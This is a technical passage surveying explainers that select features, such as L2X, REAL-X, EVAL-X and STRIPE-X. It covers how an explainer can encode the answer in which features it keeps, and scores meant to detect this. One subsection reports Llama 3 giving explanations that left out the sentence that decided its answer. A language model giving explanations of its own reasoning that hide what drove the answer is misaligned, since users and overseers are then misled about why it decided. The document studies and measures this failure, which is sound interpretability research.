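The table applies the scores to three ways of selecting features in Puli and colleagues' three-bit example. The new models and EVAL-X are assumed to predict the label as well as their inputs allow, which is only 90% of the time even with the full input.

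| Score | *a* if *c* = 1, otherwise *b* | The same, plus *c* | Always *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc accuracy, zeros | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Post-hoc accuracy, ones | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Comprehensiveness, zeros | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New model on the kept features (higher is better) | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| New model on the other features (lower is better) | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| EVAL-X, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 70% |
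| EVAL-X, average log-probability in bits | −0.64 | −0.47 | −0.88 |

Only post-hoc accuracy and the log-probability version of EVAL-X give the explainer a higher score for including *c*. The result with averaging showed that post-hoc accuracy does so because of the filler. Both retraining tests give the first selection a perfect score, even though it omits the feature that decides everything else.

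The last two rows may resolve an apparent contradiction. Hsia and colleagues report that two simple schemes for encoding the label get optimal EVAL-X scores, while Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. The proof concerns log-probabilities, but Jethani and colleagues mainly report accuracy and AUROC, which the schemes of Hsia and colleagues target. When only one bit is visible, EVAL-X gives the likelier label a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. This lowers the log-probability but doesn't change the accuracy, because the same label is still the likelier one. Anyone using EVAL-X should therefore report the log-probability as well.

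### Human judgement

People can judge explanations in several ways. They can mark the important passages themselves, guess the class from an explanation, or rate explanations directly.

DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted passage as a match if the words it shares with a passage people marked make up more than half of the words found in either. For methods that score every word, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when marked words rank above unmarked ones. People don't fully agree on what to mark. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for checking factual claims.

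DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. For the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow, a map that highlights the snow is faithful but not plausible.

People can often guess the class from almost any part of a text, which is a further problem with using their guesses to measure fidelity. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* includes a study in which three people judged each of 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension questions. The extracts were about 30% of the text for the reviews and about 20% for the questions.

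| Source of the extract | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, one continuous passage | 92% | 69% |
| Lei and colleagues' method, one continuous passage | 88% | 57% |
| Random continuous passage | 84% | 65% |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 58% |

Human accuracy on film reviews was 84% with a random passage, so the 84.4% reached with ten words selected by L2X is hard to judge without a random baseline of the same length. Continuous passages were also easier to classify than scattered words from the same source in nearly every case, so human accuracy depends partly on readability, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

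Experts' ratings can also conflict with automatic scores. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four explainers on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X, which learns from a surrogate, ranked first and also had the highest EVAL-X accuracy. The radiologists ranked the other three, all jointly trained, in the reverse of their order by EVAL-X accuracy. But those three accuracies, 54.0%, 52.3% and 51.7% on 300 test images, were too close to separate the explainers reliably, and all were near the 50% expected from guessing.

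## How an explainer can pass on the answer through its choice of features

In the paper that introduced EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to keep a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. L2X's own predictor classified 96.0% of the images correctly from that pixel. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X classified 11.4% correctly, about what it would score by predicting "1" for every image.

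The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to tell ten digits apart, so L2X's predictor must have had another source of information. The explainer receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it keeps. It can keep one pixel for every image of a 3 and a different pixel for every image of an 8, and the predictor, which trains alongside it, learns which digit each position stands for. A 784-pixel image has enough positions to encode 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The blog post *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X* gives the example of an explainer that keeps a pixel on the left of the photograph for a dog and one on the right for a cat.

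A user might notice that a single pixel is a strange explanation for classifying an image as a 3. A bad explanation is harder to notice in another case the post describes, a model that estimates from an electrocardiogram how well a heart pumps. Physicians weren't expected to be able to make this estimate, so nobody could tell by looking whether an explanation was reasonable.

### A code made of positions

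In the three-bit example, the explainer needs only two code words. It keeps *a* for label 1 and *b* for label 0. With this code, a jointly trained predictor is right 90% of the time, as often as the black box, without using the value of either bit.

The kept value can even be evidence for the wrong label. For the input (0, 1, 0), the explainer keeps *a* to signal label 1, but *a* = 0 is evidence for label 0. Someone who doesn't know the code and relies on the kept values would choose the right label 70% of the time, no more often than if the explainer always kept *a*.

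Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 generalises this. A jointly trained explainer and predictor can encode predictions with a single feature if the masked input shows which features are missing and there are at least as many features as classes. The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The explainer classifies the input and keeps only the feature assigned to the resulting class, and the predictor infers the class from that feature's position. Together they can be as accurate as a classifier that receives the full input. Matching that classifier's probabilities too may take more distinct selections than one per class, because the probabilities can differ between two inputs of the same class.

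A penalty of λ for each feature kept makes such codes more attractive. In the three-bit example, the explainer could keep *a* for label 1 and nothing for label 0, an average of half a feature. The joint objective is then −0.47 − λ/2 bits. An explainer that keeps *c* and the bit the label follows gets −0.47 − 2λ, although its explanations contain everything that determines the output.

Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, a master's thesis, traces the problem to one step in the proof of L2X's Theorem 1. The proof equates the probability of the kept values with the probability of the whole explanation, but an explanation also shows which features it keeps. Karner divides the information accordingly:

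$$I(\text{explanation};Y)=I(X_S;Y)+I(S;Y\mid X_S).$$

The first term measures how much someone could learn about the output from the kept values while ignoring how the explainer chose them. The second measures how much information the choice adds. For the code that keeps *a* or *b*, the values supply 0.12 of the total 0.53 bits and the choice supplies 0.41.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

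Lemma 2 concerns explanations that look much more reasonable. Suppose the true rule works like a decision tree, in which control-flow features determine the branch and a different set of features determines the label at the end of each branch. If the penalty grows with the number of features, the explanation that scores best under the joint objective leaves out every feature used only to choose the branch.

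An explainer can leave out the control-flow feature because the features at the end of a branch already identify that branch, just as the choice between *a* and *b* can reveal *c*. Adding the control-flow feature would only increase the penalty.

In the troponin example, the explanation would show the cardiac imaging for a patient with an abnormal level and the chest X-ray for a patient with a normal one. Each is the right test for that patient, but a doctor could not learn from either explanation that the troponin level determined which test mattered.

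### REAL-X

REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues propose as a remedy, breaks the link between the two networks. Its predictor has the same objective as EVAL-X and trains only on random masks. The explainer learns to choose masks *s* that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\|s\|_0\big],$$

where ‖*s*‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of features kept. This is almost the same as INVASE's objective, but the explainer's masks no longer affect the predictor's weights. If the explainer keeps *a* = 0 to signal label 1, the predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 and the code fails. The two networks can train side by side, or the predictor can train first. Jethani and colleagues found that both ways work about equally well.

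REAL-X uses the same score-function gradient as INVASE but adds REBAR, which computes a second gradient estimate from soft versions of the masks and uses it to cancel much of the noise in the first. This adjustment averages to zero, so it doesn't bias the gradient.

Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but the choice of features can still depend on a feature the explanation leaves out. With a penalty of 0.25 bits and a perfect predictor, the best selection is *a* alone for the input (1, 0, 1) and *b* alone for (1, 0, 0). The selections differ because of *c*, which neither explanation includes.

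### Tests with a known switch

Jethani and colleagues first used data sets 4 to 6 from Yoon's experiments, here called S1 to S3, in which feature 11 is the switch. They compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. They built BASE-X with the same gradient estimator and penalty as REAL-X but trained it jointly, so any difference between the two should come from joint training.

| Method | Switch selected, S1 / S2 / S3 (%) | Irrelevant share of selection, S1 / S2 / S3 (%) |
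|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 |
| L2X | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |

REAL-X always selected the switch, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X, especially on S1 and S2. Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra features to REAL-X's predictor, which has to handle random selections.

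According to Lemma 2, the joint methods should never select the switch. Jethani and colleagues say that INVASE sometimes selected it because its training didn't reach the optimum, and that L2X did because a large enough *k* lets it include the switch. In Yoon's test on S1, INVASE found 99.8% of the relevant features, so it must have selected the switch nearly every time. How often a joint method leaves out a control-flow feature therefore depends a good deal on its settings. Jethani and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method's own predictor the highest accuracy, which a joint predictor can reach without the switch.

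The EVAL-X scores barely reflect the difference. On S1, REAL-X's selections had an AUROC of 0.774 and an accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 0.762 and 68.5% for BASE-X's. Checking the selections against the features known to be relevant is a much better way to detect this failure than using EVAL-X.

### Digits, chest X-rays and two radiologists

For images, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest features that kept each method's own accuracy within 5% of the accuracy of a model given the full input. The full-input model was 97.8% accurate on digits and 78.0% on chest X-rays. The explainers chose single pixels from the digits and 16 × 16-pixel squares from the X-rays. The table also gives each method's mean rank in the radiologists' comparison, where 1 is best.

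| Method | Digits, own predictor (%) | Digits, EVAL-X (%) | X-rays, own predictor (%) | X-rays, EVAL-X (%) | Radiologists' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 1.08 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 | 2.29 |

The rule for choosing settings explains why L2X kept only one pixel. The researchers also tried 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels, but one was enough for L2X's predictor to pass the accuracy test. A real user would probably have chosen more. The result shows that L2X's own accuracy doesn't reveal when *k* is far too small, but it doesn't show that L2X's explanations are equally bad with 50 pixels.

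BASE-X also seems to have encoded digits in its choice of pixels, since it kept only a few or none for some digits, such as 1 and 7. INVASE, by contrast, trained poorly on so many features and kept much the same pixels for every digit, according to Jethani and colleagues. If its selection hardly varied, it can't have given the predictor much information, and most of the 93.1% must have come from the pixels' values. EVAL-X's 50.3% would then partly reflect its difficulty with selections unlike the random half of the image it trained on.

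REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. Its explainer therefore learns to select features that a near-copy of the evaluator can use, and to exploit any quirks the two share. Qin and colleagues similarly object that REAL-X finds the features that matter to its own predictor, which may not matter to another model.

The radiologists' ranking avoids this circularity, and they preferred REAL-X nearly unanimously. To diagnose an enlarged heart, a doctor compares its width with the width of the chest, and REAL-X tended to mark the edges of both. But the study had only two raters and one diagnosis, and asking whether the regions were sufficient for a diagnosis favours larger selections. L2X kept ten squares per image, while the number the other methods kept depended on the penalty.

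### Later tests of separate training

Karner tested L2X on six linear models with 16 independent, normally distributed features. For each model, Karner trained explainers to keep between 1 and 15 features, then trained a new network to predict the model's output from the mask alone, which shows which features were kept but not their values. The sign of a feature's value is random, so knowing that the explainer kept the feature shouldn't help with this prediction unless the choice encodes the output.

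When the explanation included few features, the mask alone predicted the output about as well as the full explanation did. This held until the explanation could include enough features to account for half the variance of the output. In a model with 16 equal weights, for example, it held for up to seven features. The mask stopped encoding the output when a few features had much larger weights than the rest and the explanation could include exactly that many. Karner suggests that the explainer then keeps the same features for nearly every input, so its selection can't encode the output.

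Karner then trained the predictor first, on random masks, and froze it before training the explainer, as REAL-X can do. This didn't significantly reduce the encoding and sometimes seemed to increase it. Karner also added a network that detects encoding and trained the explainer to avoid detection. The masks then revealed less about the answer, but training became very unstable and the kept features became less informative.

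The failure of separate training only partly conflicts with Jethani and colleagues' results. They measured whether the kept values support the prediction, while Karner measured whether the choice of which values to keep reveals the prediction, and an explanation can do both. Karner also tested only small linear models and has no firm explanation for the result.

Senetaire and colleagues point to a practical weakness in REAL-X's predictor. Jethani and colleagues recommend marking missing features with a value outside the range of the data, but Senetaire and colleagues say that Jethani and colleagues used zero in all their experiments, which is within the range. When a feature can have any value around zero, the best predictor has to treat exactly zero as "unknown" and 0.01 as a real measurement. Neural networks are bad at learning such jumps, and if the predictor is wrong about a subset, the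 explainer learns from its error. Values outside the range worked even worse in Senetaire and colleagues' tests.

### Testing the features left behind

DoRaR is Qin and colleagues' method, in which two generative networks rebuild complete inputs, one from the selected features and one from the rest, for the original black box to classify. For each rebuilt input, a loss *L* combines the error in the black box's prediction with the error in the reconstruction. The explainer minimises

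$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{selected}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{rest}},$$

so it looks for features that are enough to recover the class and whose absence makes this hard.

The second term is meant to remove the reward for encoding the class in the mask. A mask and its complement contain the same information, since the missing pixels determine which are present. If the first generator can infer the class from the mask, the second can infer it from the complement, so the explainer gains little from encoding it. This assumes that both generators are equally good at recognising the mask.

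When digit images were rebuilt from only four of their 49 patches, the black box classified 81.3% of them correctly using the patches DoRaR selected and 80.7% using those REAL-X selected. With 24 patches, the figures were 89.1% and 89.0%. The methods differed much more on the 25 patches left over, where accuracy was 13.0% for DoRaR and 72.8% for REAL-X. DoRaR's lead here is expected, because it is trained to reduce this accuracy and REAL-X is not.

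Qin and colleagues also made a data set for which the correct explanation was known, using recordings of 18 people moving a computer mouse. In half the recordings, they replaced 16 consecutive points with four short straight segments, and the black box learned to recognise the altered recordings with 99.78% accuracy. Each explainer selected four segments of four points. The table shows the share of each selection that fell in the altered stretch.

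| Method | Share in the altered stretch (%) |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 79.2 |
| DoRaR | 76.5 |
| Gradient map | 32.7 |
| REAL-X | 25.4 |
| LIME | 21.0 |
| VIBI | 0 |

VIBI's own predictor was 97% accurate, although its explanations contained none of the evidence. This is perhaps the clearest case of encoding outside the digit images, and VIBI's brevity term, which penalises varying the selection, didn't prevent it. REAL-X may have scored low without encoding, because one straight segment could be enough to recognise an altered recording, and finding the other three would then not help the explainer. Finding one segment in four would give a score of 25%, close to what REAL-X scored.

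### The same failure in text

Researchers working on text met this problem before Jethani and colleagues did. In Lei and colleagues' method, one network, the generator, selects words from the text, and the classifier uses only those words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the usual argument for the method, that the selected words must be responsible for the classifier's decision because it uses no others. The argument holds for the classifier, but the generator receives the whole text and can pass on its own decision through the words it selects.

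*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls the result degeneration. The paper reports training Lei and colleagues' method on reviews of beers' appearance, with a penalty for selections that exceeded 20% of the text or were split into more than three pieces. The method tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the paper treats the choice as a clue that the words served as a code. The clue is not conclusive, since drinkers may well prefer some colours.

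In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a plainer example, which they say they picked for effect. The generator selected only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if the generator selects them mainly from positive ones, a full stop predicts a positive label among the selections, and the predictor learns to rely on it. This rewards the generator for selecting full stops from positive reviews even more consistently.

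A generator and a predictor can develop a code for the label even if the generator first selects text without regard to the label. Liu and colleagues trained a generator to select 10% of each text in this way, and a predictor trained on the selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections, which suggests that they contained little sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new texts, so it had mostly learned accidental patterns. The selections did not yet encode the label, but a generator that then trains with such a predictor can learn to select text that fits these patterns, which turns them into a code.

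*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a related problem called interlocking. Once the predictor has adapted to a poor selection of words, it may make worse predictions from better words because it hasn't been trained on them, so training doesn't push the generator to change its selection.

Several earlier remedies add a component with access to the full text, to keep the predictor from relying on meaningless fragments. In one, called FR, the generator and predictor share the network that encodes the text. Liu and colleagues note that such methods can still fail, and instead propose an attacker, a second generator that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong class. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The predictor is then trained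 to give every class equal probability on the attacker's selections, so it unlearns the link between full stops and positive reviews. Liu and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed recent methods on six text and two graph data sets.

FRESH, from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, also separates the two networks, but it reverses REAL-X's order by fixing the extracts before training the classifier. The extractor gets no feedback on the classifier's performance, so training doesn't reward it for encoding the answer in its choice of extracts. However, the classifier can still exploit any pattern in that choice.

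A selector can also determine the answer without using a meaningless code. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines how methods that select features before predicting can fail. *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises two of these failures, which Jacovi and Goldberg call "Trojan explanations". In one, the extract encodes the label directly. In the other, the selector picks a class and extracts words that strongly suggest it. For example, it might classify a mixed film review as negative and pass on only the complaint about the length. A surrogate would score those words well because they support the prediction. But a reader would think that the classifier had based its prediction on the whole review, when the selector had already removed the praise.

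Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first classifies the full text, and the method then adds words to an extract until the model gives the same answer from the extract alone. This keeps the original model's accuracy, and the classifier still makes the decision. However, the final check runs the model on a fragment unlike its training texts, the problem that jointly trained predictors were meant to avoid.

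## Defining and detecting encoding

At NeurIPS 2024, Puli and colleagues proposed a definition of encoding that covers two seemingly different failures, a single pixel that identifies a digit and a film review cut down to its one complaint. An explanation encodes if the explainer's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give.

### Two routes to the reader

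Someone who receives the explanation "*a* = 1" learns two things: that *a* equals 1, and that the explainer chose *a* rather than another feature. Information about the label can arrive by either route. To separate them, let *v* be the chosen features, *u* their values, and *E<sub>v</sub>* an indicator that is 1 if the explainer chooses *v* and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if the label and *E<sub>v</sub>* are dependent once the values are known, so that

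$$P(y\mid x_v=u,\ E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=u),$$

for a set of explanations that occurs with positive probability. The label can come from the dataset or from the model's output. The definition assumes that the explainer uses only the input, so it doesn't cover label leakage.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. The shown values must leave some doubt about which features the explainer would choose, and the choice must provide information about the label beyond those values. An explainer that always keeps *a* fails the first condition because its choice is never in doubt. An explainer that flips a coin to choose between *a* and *b* meets the first condition but fails the second, because its choice is unrelated to the label.

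A selection can also depend on the input without encoding. Suppose the explainer keeps *c* together with the bit that *c* points to. The selection then includes the feature that determined it. Anyone who sees *c* = 1 already knows that the other selected bit must be *a*, so the choice of *a* adds no information.

### By position, by prediction and by hidden control flow

Puli and colleagues check the definition against three kinds of encoding. In encoding by position, the location of the kept feature reveals the answer. Their example is an explainer that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is likely. The choice of feature reveals the diagnosis, even though neither value matters. The three-bit code that keeps *a* for label 1 and *b* for label 0 also fits the definition. The value *a* = 0 alone gives label 1 a probability of 0.3, but knowing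 that the explainer chose *a* raises it to 0.9.

In encoding by prediction, the explainer first predicts the label, then shows the feature that best supports that prediction. If a review says that the day was terrible and the film was not great, the explainer shows "terrible" because it is the stronger sign of a bad review, even though it describes the day. In the three-bit example, the explainer shows a bit that agrees with the model's prediction, choosing *a* if both *a* and *b* agree. On the input (1, 1, 0) it therefore shows *a*, although the label follows *b*. Treated as ordinary evidence, the shown bit would match the label with probability 0.7, but because the explainer always picks a bit that agrees with the prediction, the correct probability is 0.9.

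In encoding by hidden control flow, the choice of which features to keep reveals a control-flow feature that the explanation leaves out. The familiar example is the switching selection, which keeps *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0, so keeping *a* reveals that *c* = 1.

*Hide&Seek* describes a partial form of this. It defines a switch feature as one that affects the label only through which part of its range it falls in, such as whether a temperature is above or below 20 °C. A jointly trained explainer can include the switch when it falls in one part and omit it when it falls in the other, so that the omission reveals which part it is in. For three bits with *c* as the switch, it would keep *a* and *c* when *c* = 1 but only *b* when *c* = 0. The paper proves that this scores better than the honest selection under the joint objective when the penalty per feature is small, and that the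 explainer can omit the switch at least as often as the switch falls in the most common part of its range. Unlike Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 2, the proof doesn't require each branch to use different features.

When the switch was the sign of a normally distributed feature, this guaranteed omission rate was 50%. INVASE selected the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Adding the switch by hand where INVASE had missed it raised the share of relevant features found to at least 99.8% on all three data sets, so INVASE had missed almost no other relevant features. But the theorem only establishes what a pair of networks could do, and in one set of runs with slightly correlated features, INVASE selected the switch only 6% of the time.

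### Weak and strong detection

A score for explanations weakly detects encoding if no explanation with the best possible score encodes. It strongly detects encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every explanation that does. Someone comparing two imperfect explainers needs strong detection.

Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and FRESH do neither, because both give the switching selection a perfect score. When *c* = 1, the selection leaves out *b* and *c*. The label then depends on *a*, so *b* doesn't help predict it, and *c* never does on its own. When *c* = 0, the selection leaves out *a* and *c*, which don't help either, so a new model trained on the omitted features can only guess. The original version of FRESH, which uses the kept features instead, also gives this selection a perfect score.

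EVAL-X with log-probabilities detects encoding weakly, in the sense that an explanation reaches the best possible score only if the values it shows contain all the input's information about the label. The input determines which values the explainer chooses, so the choice itself cannot then add any information. When Puli and colleagues scored simulated explanations by accuracy or AUROC instead, the selections that encode by prediction and by hidden control flow tied with the best.

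Weak detection doesn't help if the explainer can't reach the best score, for example because it is allowed to show only one feature. For the three-bit example, Puli and colleagues compute EVAL-X scores of −0.44 nats for the switching selection, −0.61 for always keeping *a*, and −0.69 for always keeping *c* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). EVAL-X ranks an encoding selection above two that cannot encode, so it isn't a strong detector.

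The switching selection also has the highest EVAL-X score possible with one feature, −0.44. Any other selection that reaches this score encodes too. On every input, it must keep a bit that matches the model's prediction, so its choice of bit always raises the probability of the predicted label from 0.7 to 0.9.

### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, the remedy Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a measure of encoding from EVAL-X:

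$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{(v,u)}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=u)\big].$$

The expectation is over the explanations the explainer produces. The mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears when someone who knows the values of these features also learns whether the explainer would choose them. It is zero for every explanation exactly when the explainer doesn't encode.

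With the switching selection and *a* = 1, label 1 has a probability of 0.7, so the entropy is 0.61 nats. The explainer chooses *a* half the time, and then the probability is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33. The other half of the time, *c* is 0, the label follows *b*, and the entropy is 0.69. The average entropy is 0.51, so the encoding term is 0.61 − 0.51 = 0.10. The table uses a weight α of 20, as do all the published experiments.

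| Selection | EVAL-X | Encoding term | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the bit it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| *a* and *c* if *c* = 1, otherwise *b* alone | −0.38 | 0.05 | −1.40 |
| *a* if *c* = 1, otherwise *b* | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| A bit that agrees with the prediction | −0.44 | 0.22 | −4.91 |
| *a* if the prediction is 1, otherwise *b* | −0.61 | 0.29 | −6.33 |
| Always *a* | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
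| Always *c* | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The proof that STRIPE-X strongly detects encoding uses a lower bound on the scores of non-encoding explanations and an upper bound on the scores of all explanations. If an explanation doesn't encode, its values give the correct label probabilities for a reader who has the explanation, and correct probabilities on average score at least as well as guessing from the label's overall frequency. The lower bound is therefore minus the label's entropy, here −0.69. No explanation can score higher than the full input, here −0.33. A penalty larger than the difference, 0.37 nats, pushes any encoding explanation below the lower bound.

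A weight of 3.6 is certain to be enough for the switching selection, but that selection already falls below "always *a*" at a weight of about 1.7 and below "always *c*" at about 2.5.

To estimate the encoding term on real data, Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the shown values whether the explainer would choose these features. The classifier predicts once with the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice and the label are related, and the explanation encodes. To avoid training a classifier for each explainer, they also describe using a generative model to draw complete inputs that fit the shown values and a given label, then running the explainer on each input to see how often it makes the same choice.

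### Dogs, cats and a coloured square

Puli and colleagues first added two irrelevant bits to the three-bit example and built a version with continuous values. On both, STRIPE-X scored all three kinds of encoding below the floor and a constant selection above it.

They then built images from four patches. The two on the left are plain colours and the two on the right are photographs, each of a cat or a dog. The label comes from the upper photograph if the top left patch is blue, and from the lower one if it is red. Higher scores are better in every column.

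| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| By position: one of the two colour patches | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| By prediction: the patch that best supports the answer | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Hidden control flow: the right photograph without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

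The rankings match the theory. ROAR gives two of the encoding selections the same score as the honest one, EVAL-X ranks those two above the constant selection, and STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding selections at the bottom.

The sizes of the scores fit the theory less well. If the networks recognised every animal, the honest selection would score 0 on EVAL-X, since it determines the label completely. The encoding term for hidden control flow should be 0.22 nats if colours and animals are equally common, but the published scores imply an estimate of 0.02. With a weight of 10 instead of 20, that encoding selection would have scored about −0.64, above the floor. Puli and colleagues report that a weight of 20 put the known encoding explanations below the known honest ones, so these experiments can't show that 20 is right for an unfamiliar explainer.

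### Encoding by REAL-X under a size limit

REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks to prevent the explainer and predictor from learning a shared code. Puli and colleagues limited its selections to one feature on the simulated data and one patch on the images. The selections matched the hidden-control-flow pattern on at least 80% of the simulated inputs and on every image, and their STRIPE-X scores fell below the floor.

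Poor training can't explain this, because the best single feature for each simulated input was found by direct search, without training an explainer. REAL-X maximises the same quantity that EVAL-X measures, and when only one feature is allowed, the selection that maximises it encodes. In Jethani and colleagues' tests, which used a penalty instead of a fixed limit, REAL-X selected the switch every time. A tight limit can therefore bring encoding back even when the predictor is trained separately from the explainer.

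Karner reaches the opposite conclusion in the 2026 thesis, although its definition of encoding is equivalent to Puli and colleagues'. Karner computes "exact" explanations of a fixed size with the formula in L2X's Theorem 1 and calls them provably free of encoding. The proof establishes that these explanations maximise the information in the kept values, but not that the choice of which values to keep adds none. In the three-bit example with one feature, the formula yields the switching selection, in which the values supply 0.25 nats and the choice another 0.12.

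Karner's experiments missed the problem because they tested for encoding by predicting the output from the mask alone. In the switching selection, the mask reveals only *c*, which doesn't help predict the label without the kept value. The same thing probably happened in Karner's linear model with 16 equal weights. The formula there keeps features so that the omitted terms come as close as possible to cancelling out, so a reader who knows the rule can estimate the output by adding up the visible terms. For a reader who doesn't know the rule, eight visible features would leave half the output's variance unexplained. Networks trained on the exact explanations predicted the output almost perfectly at all but the smallest sizes, and much of that accuracy must have come from the choice of which features to keep.

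### Words chosen by a language model

An explanation can also encode without a trained explainer. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 two-sentence film reviews. The first sentence applies one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film. The second, the control-flow feature, either confirms this or says to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment and the words that mattered.

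For a review that described a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, Llama 3 named only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it named only "resplendent". It must have used the second sentence to find the right adjective each time, but it didn't list that sentence. On more than 70% of the data, it named the film's adjective but omitted the words that determined which adjective that was.

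The explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.50 and an encoding term of 0.11, close to that of the switching selection. Their STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the floor of −0.69. These figures cover the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of the reviews.

Puli and colleagues stress that Llama 3 encoded despite a prompt meant to prevent it. But the prompt told the model both to include every word it had looked at and to select as few words as possible, and these instructions can conflict. The model may have omitted words partly because of the second instruction. A test without that instruction would better show whether language models omit control words by default.

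### Encoding in ordinary attribution methods

Schwenke and Atzmueller looked for encoding in 12 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. None of the methods trains an explainer together with a predictor. On their logic-gate data, they blanked out the low-scoring inputs and trained new networks on the rest, for a total of 33,600 networks including the originals. They then looked for pairs of examples whose relevant inputs had become identical after blanking but which the new network still correctly assigned to different classes. The network must have distinguished such a pair using the inputs that never affect the label, through either their values or whether the method had blanked them.

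Such pairs were rare for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and two other methods on the simpler data. With inputs that could take four values and an XOR gate (true if exactly one of its inputs is true) at the top, they appeared consistently for every method. Some may be lucky guesses, since a network that reacts to irrelevant inputs will sometimes be right. But the new networks were also considerably more accurate than logic alone should have allowed, given the remaining values. For the XOR data, statistical guessing didn't fully account for the extra accuracy either. Schwenke and Atzmueller don't know what causes the effect.

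Puli and colleagues show one way encoding can arise when attention weights are used as explanations. They construct a small model that predicts as well as possible and places all its attention on the first feature when a third feature is positive, and on the second when the third is negative. The third feature directs the attention but receives none. If the feature with the most attention is taken as the explanation, the explanation switches between the first two features and never includes the third, even though the weights accurately record part of the computation.

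### What the penalty can miss

The theorem about STRIPE-X guarantees a sufficient weight for each pair of explanations, but not one weight for all pairs, and for any fixed weight some encoding will go undetected. Suppose an explainer shows the honest pair on 99% of inputs and uses the switching selection on the remaining 1%, chosen by an irrelevant feature. The encoding term falls to about 0.000006 nats. At a weight of 20, STRIPE-X is −0.33, which matches the honest pair's score to two decimals.

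The term shrinks so much because rarity reduces it in two ways. Encoding explanations make up only 1% of the average, and for each one, learning whether the explainer would make that rare choice gives little information. The second effect also weakens the penalty for an explainer that always encodes but uses many different selections. An explainer that picks ten words from a long review, for example, will hardly ever repeat a selection. If an explainer has 1,000 selections, each equally likely whatever the values, the encoding term can't exceed 0.008 nats, so a weight of 20 subtracts at most 0.16.

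Karner's way of dividing the information avoids this second problem. It measures how far the label's probability moves when the reader learns that the explainer made this choice, and this shift doesn't shrink as the number of selections grows. One could estimate it by training a new network on the finished explanations and subtracting the EVAL-X score from that network's score. For the switching selection, this gives −0.33 + 0.44, or about 0.12 after rounding.

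A larger weight is risky because it also magnifies errors. In the three-bit example, with a weight of 20, overestimating the encoding term by 0.02 nats pushes the honest pair below the floor.

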